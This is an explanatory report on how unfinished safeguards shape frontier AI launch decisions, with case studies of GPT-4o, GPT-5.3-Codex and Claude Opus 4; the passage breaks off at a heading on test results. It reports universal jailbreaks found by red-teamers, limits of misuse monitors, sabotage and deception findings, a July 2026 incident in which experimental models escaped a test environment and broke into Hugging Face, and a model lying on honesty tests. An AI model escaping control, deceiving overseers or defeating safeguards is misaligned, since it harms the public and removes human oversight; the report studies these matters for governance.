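# Safeguard readiness as a constraint on AI release decisions

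## How unfinished safeguards can hold up a launch

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. They mainly check whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or speed up AI research. A company can still release a model that has such an ability, but it first adds safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as filters against misuse, monitoring of users and protection against theft. Engineers need time to build and test these safeguards, and the model is sometimes ready before the safeguards are.

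All three companies have published policies for that situation. The policies contain release gates, which are rules that block a launch until stated conditions are met. One condition is readiness, which means that whoever has the authority to decide has judged that a safeguard meets its required standard. Between 2024 and 2026, companies postponed or narrowed several launches and gave unfinished safeguards as a reason, while other launches went ahead despite unfinished safeguards. It is hard to tell from outside whether the engineers changed the executives' decisions or only supplied an explanation for them, because a company's announcement would read much the same in both cases.

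### From a trained model to a public release

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests of what a model can do. To find out what a capable attacker could get out of the model, staff test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best supporting software available. For each test, they set in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections under the developer's own policy. OpenAI has two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

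OpenAI weighs the scores with other evidence, and its reviewers can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by outside experts. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was still far enough below the threshold. If they could not, the company would apply the stronger protections as though the model had crossed it. This is called precautionary activation. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI reported doing the same with some of its own models. Doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold can therefore be enough to add months of safeguard work to a launch.

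OpenAI's staff then list the plausible ways the model could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and choose how to measure that safeguard and what score it must reach. The kinds of protection required depend on the threshold the model has met. A model that is High in biology needs both security controls and misuse protections before outsiders can use it, whereas one that is High only in AI self-improvement needs just the security controls. Anthropic worked with fixed packages called AI Safety Level Standards. The one relevant to the 2025 cases, ASL-3, combines deployment safeguards against misuse with security safeguards against theft.

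Engineers then build the protections and try to break them. A typical component is a classifier, a separate model that checks inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags or blocks dangerous content. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the protections across most questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic required evidence that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from the system consistently. It deliberately did not specify how many hours the testers should spend, how much access they should have or what result would count as a failure. It reasoned that a good pass mark depends on other things, such as how fast the company can fix a newly found jailbreak. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves readiness a matter of judgement, so two competent engineers could look at the same test results and disagree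 about whether the protections are ready.

In the last step, staff write a Safeguards Report that describes the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk, and the people with authority decide whether to sign off.

OpenAI has committed to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before it formally finds that the model has done so. It also expects most launches to reuse safeguards from earlier ones. Safeguards are therefore most likely to be late when a model is the first to cross a threshold.

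### What can be late

Misuse protections are the most familiar cause of delay. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers, monitoring and banning abusive accounts, and they matter once outsiders can use the model. Fewer or better-known users mean less exposure, so a company with unfinished classifiers can choose a limited release instead of waiting, giving only selected users access to the model or its riskiest abilities. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as one of three arguments that a model is safe against malicious users, along with robust refusals and effective monitoring.

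Security safeguards protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and they exist from training onwards, so postponing the launch does little by itself to stop a thief. Anthropic therefore said that if the security half of ASL-3 was unfinished, it would pause the training of any model as capable as the one that needed protecting. An unfinished deployment half would not stop training. It expected the standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, which is too much work to leave to the last weeks before a launch. The systems researchers use to train and test models also need securing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this work had brought great cost and delay to its research.

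Developers can also run short of evaluation tools and of staff time to use them. Anthropic first planned comprehensive tests every three months, but lengthened the interval to six because the shorter one pushed teams to test often rather than improve their methods. Missing evidence has also delayed OpenAI releases, even though nobody had yet found a safeguard inadequate. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, testified about its work in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Kolter as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He added that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model many other times.

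### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI does not say who writes its readiness reports, but the evidence in them comes from technical staff. A December 2025 job listing made the company's head of preparedness responsible for developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

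The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend launch, ask for more testing, or find them insufficient and propose better safeguards or other conditions of release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as targeted and cause as little disruption as possible. The group only advises, and the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision. That person can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and the Safety and Security Committee reviews decisions on the board's behalf.

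An engineer at OpenAI who thinks a classifier is not ready therefore cannot stop a launch. The engineer has to persuade the advisory group, which has to persuade the chief executive. If that fails, the board's committee would have to step in, and it depends on what others tell it. The arrangement also blurs what counts as a waiver, which is a decision to proceed although a release condition is unmet. OpenAI's condition is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the chief executive has the last word inside the company on whether they do. A chief executive who wants to launch over the engineers' objections can simply find the remaining risk acceptable, without declaring an exception. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* did not change who decides, and refers readers back to the 2025 rules on that question. It does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining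 risk is too high, and breaking that commitment can bring penalties under Californian law. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documents before major training runs continue, well before any launch.

Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, staff compiled a Capability Report and, if a model needed stronger protection, a Safeguards Report, each with a recommendation on deployment. The reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job was to reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making the policy work. These two made the final decision, and for high-stakes questions they would probably ask for comments from inside and outside the company first. Before going ahead with a launch, they had to show their decision, the report and any comments to the Board of Directors and the Long-Term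 Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

That last duty required disclosure but gave the Board no vote. Anthropic's policy does not give its Board express power to reverse a particular launch, as the OpenAI board has, although a board has general authority over its executives in any case. The Board's formal approval applied to changes in the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer's listed duties did include approving deployments, so one designated employee besides the chief executive had a share in the decision. At OpenAI, nobody below the chief executive has an equivalent share unless the chief executive delegates it. How much the officer's approval mattered would depend on what happened when the officer and the chief executive disagreed, and the policy contains no rule for that.

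Anthropic also planned for late safeguards. The two officials could approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler to put in place, if they gave the same level of assurance as the full standard. Examples included blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for questions in a dangerous field, and making the automated monitoring more sensitive. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, which it expected to do rarely. It revised the policy in 2026, when it had safeguards that could not be ready in time.

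Google DeepMind has a similar rule but gives less detail about who makes the decision. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said general release would require a corporate governance body to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), external release is allowed only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The company does not identify who sits in that function, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a readiness judgement from the engineer to the release decision.

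### When a rival has already released

A developer can also lower its safeguard requirements while engineers are still working to meet them. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its required safeguards in a given field if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable protections. The argument is that if the dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, OpenAI's release adds less risk and its safeguards prevent less harm.

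To use the clause, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival's system fits the description. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. To prevent a race to the bottom, it must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. But safeguards only slightly more protective than a careless rival's would satisfy this comparison, and they may fall far below the original standard if the rival's are very weak. The main limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is therefore the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

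Under the clause, an unfinished safeguard can stop holding up a launch even if engineers never finish it. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge a formal adjustment, but its Safety Advisory Group can reach a similar result without an announcement, because it already considers other companies' deployments when it judges whether safeguards suffice. Google DeepMind likewise counts weaker protections on other companies' public models as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic's version, in a footnote, was broader in one respect because it could apply when a rival was on track to pass a threshold soon but had not yet done so. If Anthropic then lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own contribution, and press the US government to regulate.

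### A worked schedule

An invented example shows how one late item controls a launch date. A company has a model that is ready in week 10. Its capability tests end in week 12, its security work in week 14 and its misuse classifiers in week 15. The work runs in parallel, the company will not launch until everything is ready, and sign-off takes no extra time. The launch then falls in the latest of the four weeks:

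launch week = max(10, 12, 14, 15) = 15

The classifiers are the binding constraint, the unfinished item that sets the launch date. If the engineers finish them two weeks sooner, in week 13, the launch moves up only to week 14, because security then becomes the binding constraint.

| Change to the plan | Tests | Security | Classifiers | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | week 12 | week 14 | week 15 | week 15 |
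| Classifiers two weeks sooner | week 12 | week 14 | week 13 | week 14 |
| Security two weeks sooner | week 12 | week 12 | week 15 | week 15 |
| Both two weeks sooner | week 12 | week 12 | week 13 | week 13 |

The launch would not happen sooner if this company's security team worked faster, as the third row shows. The team could also finish a week late without delaying the launch. In week 14, security is ready but the classifiers are not, so an executive who says then that the launch is waiting for "safety and security" is wrong about security.

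The start date of safeguard work matters as much as its speed. Suppose the classifiers take five weeks to build, but the team doesn't start until the test results arrive in week 12. The classifiers are then ready in week 17, which delays the launch by two weeks from week 15. The team could avoid this delay by starting before the tests show whether the model has crossed a threshold.

If a fifth item is that the company won't have enough computing capacity to serve customers until week 16, the launch moves to week 16. The classifiers, ready in week 15, no longer determine the date. Suppose the company tells the public in week 14 that it is holding the model back until its misuse protections are ready. The protections are indeed unfinished, but the statement is misleading because the launch would have to wait for computing capacity even after they were ready.

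### Leverage or pretext

The computing shortage makes the stated safety reason a pretext, because the launch would have been delayed anyway. Engineers have leverage, by contrast, when their judgements about readiness change the date or terms of a release from what executives would otherwise choose. The safety reason was a pretext if the launch would have come on the same day even with the safeguard ready. If the launch would have come sooner, the unfinished safeguard did delay it, and the engineers had leverage to the extent that executives would have gone ahead without their judgement.

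Whether an unfinished safeguard delayed a launch has to be inferred from indirect evidence, because nobody can observe when the launch would otherwise have happened. An announced launch date is among the best evidence, since it records what executives intended before the safeguard became a problem. Missing a public date is also embarrassing, so the safeguard is less likely to be a convenient excuse. But many companies announce no date, and a planner who expects the classifiers to be ready in week 15 may schedule the launch for that week. The engineers' estimate then affects the launch date without causing a visible delay.

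Criteria that the company set in advance help in a similar way. If engineers wrote down a pass mark in March, missed it in May and launched after meeting it in June, executives could not easily have invented the readiness judgement afterwards. A standard that changed shortly before the launch makes the judgement less credible, particularly if the change removed the item that was late. Such a change does not prove the judgement was unsound, because engineers sometimes learn during testing that a requirement was badly written. It matters who asked for the change and whether they gave a technical reason before the deadline was close or only afterwards.

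Lost sales, idle computers and a competitor's gains during a delay all suggest that executives would have preferred to launch. The claim that safeguards caused the delay deserves more suspicion if the delay did the company no harm or suited it commercially. Other possible causes also have to be ruled out, such as an unfinished product, a shortage of computing capacity, a government request or a decision to launch alongside something else. Any one of these is enough to explain the launch date if it would have lasted as long as the safeguard work did.

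Kolter's testimony is good but incomplete evidence. It establishes that OpenAI's board committee asked for delays and, by his account, met no pushback. Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. Because the models, planned dates and reasons are unknown, the lack of pushback could mean that executives respected the committee's authority or that the requests caused them little disruption. It is also unclear from the testimony whether engineers had raised the concerns behind the requests or the committee had identified them itself.

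A third possibility is that engineers shape the terms of a release but not its date. Suppose that executives in the invented company insist on launching in week 14, a week before the classifiers are ready, but the engineers persuade them to admit only vetted customers at first and to block most questions about dangerous biology. The launch date stays the same, but the public does not get the product that executives had planned to sell. Company policies make this outcome easy to reach. OpenAI's advisory group can propose other deployment conditions, Anthropic's interim measures worked by blocking or downgrading answers, and Google DeepMind treats a small private release as less risky than a large public one. To recognise this outcome, one has to compare the access that executives first intended with the access that users received on the first day, and find out whether the restrictions ended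 when the safeguards were ready or stayed in place for some other reason.

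## GPT-4o and GPT-5.3-Codex: two launches that did not wait

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, before the safety team had tested it for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was the company's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, then in its first version. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or below. The safety team had about a week to run the tests needed for that rating.

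### One week of testing for GPT-4o

In July 2024, The Washington Post described that week in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter, speaking anonymously, said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet the launch date. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Employees complained about the short testing period, although they expected GPT-4o to pass.

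A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. He said that in the weeks before, his team had rehearsed them and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model arrived. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them. Held added that the company had committed to allow more time in future.

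The two sides agree on the main facts but disagree about whether a week was enough. Both could be right, since a team can run every planned test in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result. Nobody told the newspaper that the tests had found a dangerous ability or that executives had ignored such a finding. Jan Leike, who co-led a separate team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about the company's priorities in general and adds little to what is known about these tests.

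The preparedness team did win one concession. In April, when the representative realised that the schedule would be tight, he agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This gave the team some influence over which model was released, but none over the date. To use that influence, the team had to find a problem within the week and explain it to an advisory group that had little time to read the results. The tests apparently found nothing alarming, so nobody learned whether the executives would have kept to the plan.

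### How a fixed date uses up testing time

When a company launches only after everything is ready, the slowest item sets the date. When executives fix the date instead, testers get whatever time is left:

testing time = launch week − week the model is ready − weeks needed for review

Suppose the launch is fixed for week 15 and reviewers need one week. If the model is ready in week 10, the testers have four weeks. If training overruns and the model arrives in week 13, they have one. Because testing comes near the end, delays in earlier work leave less time for it. Rehearsals help, as they did with GPT-4o, because they move preparation out of the final week, but testers still have to wait for the finished model.

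A team with one week will start with the automated tests, drop the slower studies, and spend less effort drawing out the model's full abilities. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw them out as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better methods. Less effort produces a lower score but doesn't make the model less capable in the hands of a determined attacker. Hurried testers are therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one that does not exist.

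Under the rule that applied to GPT-4o, an ability that the testers missed could not stop the launch. Under precautionary activation, doubt about a model's abilities is enough to trigger the protections. Incomplete tests leave that doubt in place, so executives who want to avoid the protections have a reason to give testers more time.

OpenAI did not publish the GPT-4o system card, its public safety report on the model, until 8 August 2024, about three months after the launch. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June, and that tests of the version for software developers were still running when it wrote the report. Safety testing of GPT-4o therefore lasted far longer than the single week, which refers to the evaluations for catastrophic risk. Some of the outside testing after May may have covered the multimedia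 features that OpenAI had held back, in which case it still came before the release it was meant to inform.

### The 2025 reports on testing time

Nine months later, on 11 April, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) called OpenAI's commitment to allow more time into question. According to a summary of the article, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and other groups had recently been given just days to evaluate the company's models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) noted that the company had previously allowed months. The Financial Times' sources also said that the testing was less thorough and had fewer resources.

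When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published four days after the story ran. In it, OpenAI argued that it could now improve and release models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, plus occasional slower studies to check that those tests still worked. On this view, a shorter testing period can be a sign of progress, because a team that has already built its tests can finish in days work that used to take months.

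That argument is fair for abilities that already have good tests. For a new kind of ability, somebody first has to invent a test and check that it measures the right thing, and automation does not shorten that work much. Automation also would not explain why the newspaper's sources found the testing less thorough. OpenAI has not published how long it tested each model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from efficiency and how much from haste. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether it had done it. That makes it hard for employees to object when the company breaks a promise.

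### What OpenAI had ready for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing and testing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, meaning that it may remove obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable, but it was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. On the most realistic test, a set of simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

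OpenAI had spent months preparing safeguards against misuse, and it launched with several in place:

- It had trained the model to refuse requests for clearly harmful actions, such as stealing credentials or attacking someone else's system.
- A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second, slower model judged whether they were dangerous.
- Staff and automated systems tracked suspicious accounts, which OpenAI could warn, restrict or ban.
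- Users who often asked for risky but potentially legitimate help, such as finding exploitable flaws, had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

OpenAI also withheld full API access at first, though paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately. The API lets customers build a model into their own software and run it automatically at scale. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI was keeping such sensitive uses behind additional safeguards. Concern about misuse appears to have limited the release without delaying it. OpenAI has not said whether executives had planned to open the API on the same day, or whether engineers persuaded them to wait.

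The safeguards had known weaknesses. OpenAI gave outside testers six dangerous requests and asked them to find universal jailbreaks that would get GPT-5.3-Codex to answer all six. In 1,375 hours of work, the testers submitted 21 attempts, of which six succeeded completely and 14 worked on at least four of the requests. In a separate exercise, testers found 132 dangerous prompts or answers that the model should have blocked but did not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of requests.

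OpenAI judged that the six complete jailbreaks were "not blocking" and said it would fix them after launch. It reasoned that the testers had attacked only one of several protections, and that a user who got past it could still lose their account. That is a reasonable defence, but the account monitoring relied partly on flags from the model the testers had fooled. On deliberately difficult examples, that model caught 78% of dangerous prompts and 89% of dangerous answers, and most of its alarms were false. The Safety Advisory Group nevertheless found that the safeguards as a whole sufficiently minimised the risk, so the launch needed no waiver for the jailbreaks.

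### The missing misalignment safeguards

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its own framework required. A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The group argued that the omission also broke SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

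SB 53 requires large AI developers, those with annual revenue of $500 million or more (Fortune, 2026), to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance, but it leaves companies broad freedom to choose and revise their own safeguards. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting a plan, being honest about it and not violating it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Once the law was in force, an unclear sentence in a company's framework could become a legal problem.

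The sentence in question is in a table, where OpenAI listed the safeguards it would require for models that are High in cybersecurity. These include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which means heavy use of the model by OpenAI itself. The entry contains no further condition, but the next column, which describes the risk, has a passage that begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause severe harm, without human direction.

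In the system card, OpenAI called its wording about autonomy "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. This reading has some logic, because the safeguards exist to counter the risk in the neighbouring column, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to cause it.

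Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. An appendix to the framework supports him. It lists several arguments OpenAI could use to show that it had adequately controlled the risk of misalignment. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is tests for long-range autonomy. This implies that OpenAI should make this argument within its safeguards assessment and support it with tests. Under OpenAI's later reading, a model that lacks autonomy doesn't need such an assessment.

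By its own account, OpenAI also lacked a robust evaluation or threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Outside evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular found weaknesses in long-term planning, and in its *Model Evaluation* the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. But a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but was much better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do.

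This evidence makes it plausible that GPT-5.3-Codex could not operate alone reliably, but it does not rule the ability out. OpenAI had treated the same kind of doubt about hacking as a reason to apply stronger protections, yet it treated the lack of clear evidence of autonomy as a reason not to. The two abilities overlap, since OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate complete cyber operations, and its own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack without human direction. They are not identical, because an autonomous attacker might also need to trick people into giving it access, but the overlap makes the difference in treatment hard to justify.

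Nobody disputes that the safeguards fell short of the standard, if the standard applied. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but the system reviewed the models' actions only afterwards, and the company wrote that it could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal use. Strictly, the requirement concerned OpenAI's own use of the model, so the missing safeguard should have limited that use but need not have delayed the public launch. The company might have met the requirement by restricting employees' access while releasing the model to customers on time.

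### No ruling on the allegation

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it has not announced a finding on the allegation. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's view, notes that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a launch.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again asked whether OpenAI had properly put in place the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The break-in shows that a developer can have serious failures of control over models it still uses only internally. Because it involved different models, though, it does not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

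California sued OpenAI over that incident on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists unfair competition and public nuisance at its head as the legal grounds, and the case centres on the July attack. The state is seeking court-ordered changes at the company and $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A judgment would not necessarily settle whether the February launch complied with SB 53.

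### Shortened tests and a disputed gate

With GPT-4o, everyone accepted that the release gate applied, but executives set a launch date that left less time to check whether the model met it, and staff objected. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI finished its review and published an unusually frank account of the limits of its monitoring, but decided that the relevant gate did not apply. No employee is on record as objecting to that decision, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so executives are not known to have overruled their engineers in this case.

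The two cases need different remedies. The GPT-4o testers would have benefited from more time and from a launch date that moved when the model arrived late. Neither would have changed the outcome for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had decided that the requirement did not cover that model, so even a firm judgement that the monitoring was inadequate could not have restricted its use.

Other developers have made similar arguments. Gallagher reports that xAI, the developer of Grok, set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

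A company can make such arguments more credible by settling the scope of a rule before it knows which model the rule will affect. OpenAI had published its framework almost ten months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified any confusing wording before the release. OpenAI published its interpretation on launch day, in the safety report for the first model the requirement could have applied to.

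## Claude Opus 4, 2025: safeguards built before they were known to be needed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, the protections its policy required for models that could help people without expert training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was such a model. Its engineers had built the new protections in advance and tried them on older models, whereas OpenAI's testers could not start testing until GPT-4o was finished.

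### A deadline without a date

Almost a year earlier, on 30 May 2024, Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training, gave an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that someone on a safety team asked him about once a week when a model would reach ASL-3. The safety teams had to be ready when a model acquired a certain ability, and nobody, including Joseph, could predict when that would happen.

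Joseph argued that the policy put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because unfinished protections would stop the company from earning money on a new model. The policy also judged safety teams on whether the protections worked, rather than on the money or effort spent. To give the teams time, Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. Joseph said it would be "really scary" if only a week of training separated the warning from the danger.

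Joseph was defending his own company's policy, so his general claims about its culture deserve some caution. The weekly question is better evidence because it is a specific habit he saw himself. It suggests that safety staff thought a late safeguard could delay a launch, a year before any model release tested that belief.

### Why Anthropic did not wait for proof

The ASL-3 threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was far enough below this threshold to launch under the older ASL-2 protections, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests. But the model had improved on tests related to biological weapons. As Anthropic explained in *Activating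 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary. It wanted to be prepared and expected the first version of the protections to need a lot of repair.

Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic also ran trials comparing how well novices planned a biological weapon with different tools. According to Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 performed significantly better than Google search or earlier models. Kaplan added that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, though it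 did not claim to know that it was.

Under the policy's rule of precautionary activation, that doubt was enough to require the new protections. Anthropic called its decision proactive, and in a sense it was, because the company had chosen early in the year to prepare them. But by May, the test results meant that it could not launch Opus 4 without them unless it could resolve the doubt. It launched the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the old protections because that model had improved less.

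Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on this policy, wrote in February 2026 that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. By then it had run a well-funded randomised trial. A rule requiring safeguards only after proof of danger would therefore have left Opus 4 without them for at least nine months.

### What ASL-3 required

To meet the deployment half of ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that it was "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous ability. It had to work out how an attacker might use the model, then build and test several layers of defence. It also had to repair breaches promptly, decide in advance what evidence would show that the defences were working, and set rules for trusted users and for copies of the model that partner companies host.

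Anthropic had to define "robust" before it could decide whether it was ready. In the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it took the word to mean identifying the most likely paths by which a model could help someone make such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that a stricter definition might also require protection against unlikely paths, or defences that never fail, but thought the burden of meeting those requirements would be out of proportion to the benefit.

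Anthropic had a sensible reason for this interpretation. When it wrote the requirement, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the requirement was mainly meant to change that. But the company chose the interpretation in the same document in which it concluded that it had met the standard, so outsiders can check its argument but have no earlier threshold to compare it with.

The argument also assumes that a novice attacker would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, an assumption Anthropic made after consulting biosecurity specialists. Such an attacker needs a jailbreak that works on nearly every question and keeps working. Someone who could get a complete plan in one afternoon would need only a much more limited jailbreak, and Anthropic admitted that its protections gave less assurance in that case.

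Anthropic had to strongly protect the model weights against most people who might try to steal them, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some of its own employees. It did not have to stop governments that targeted it specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

### From a written list to a filter

The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers that could block an exchange while it was happening. Engineers first wrote a list, called a constitution, that sorted uses of the model into three groups: forbidden uses, acceptable uses that touch on the same subjects, and plainly acceptable uses. Language models then wrote many example questions and answers for each group, and the engineers trained the classifiers on these examples. Without the middle group, the classifiers would tend to block legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as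 chemistry.

At first the classifiers covered only some biological weapons. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was concentrating on the worst weapons, such as those that might cause a pandemic, rather than trying to block help with every weapon that could kill people. Part of the reason was commercial, since a model that refused too many legitimate questions would be less useful than its rivals. Narrower classifiers were also easier to finish.

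Engineers expected some attacks to get past the filter, so they added slower measures as a backup. A second group of classifiers examined conversations afterwards. These could be larger and more accurate because no user was waiting for them, but they could not stop an answer the model had already given. Outside firms searched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on sale.

Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also put the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ran a bug bounty through the security company HackerOne, paying people who found ways to break them. This let its engineers test the classifiers against skilled attackers without using Opus 4. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. One researcher received $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic then patched.

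Engineers repair such a flaw by having a language model write many variations on the reported attack and training the classifier to recognise them. In a trial on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing, Anthropic trained the classifier on attacks from the first half of the period and tested it on attacks from the second half. The share of these later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. A flaw in the basic design could take weeks or months to fix.

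Some customers, such as biology companies, need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic offered them exemptions after checking that each was a legitimate organisation, had basic security and had followed the usage rules. It continued to monitor exempted customers and could switch the classifiers back on.

### Test results and costs

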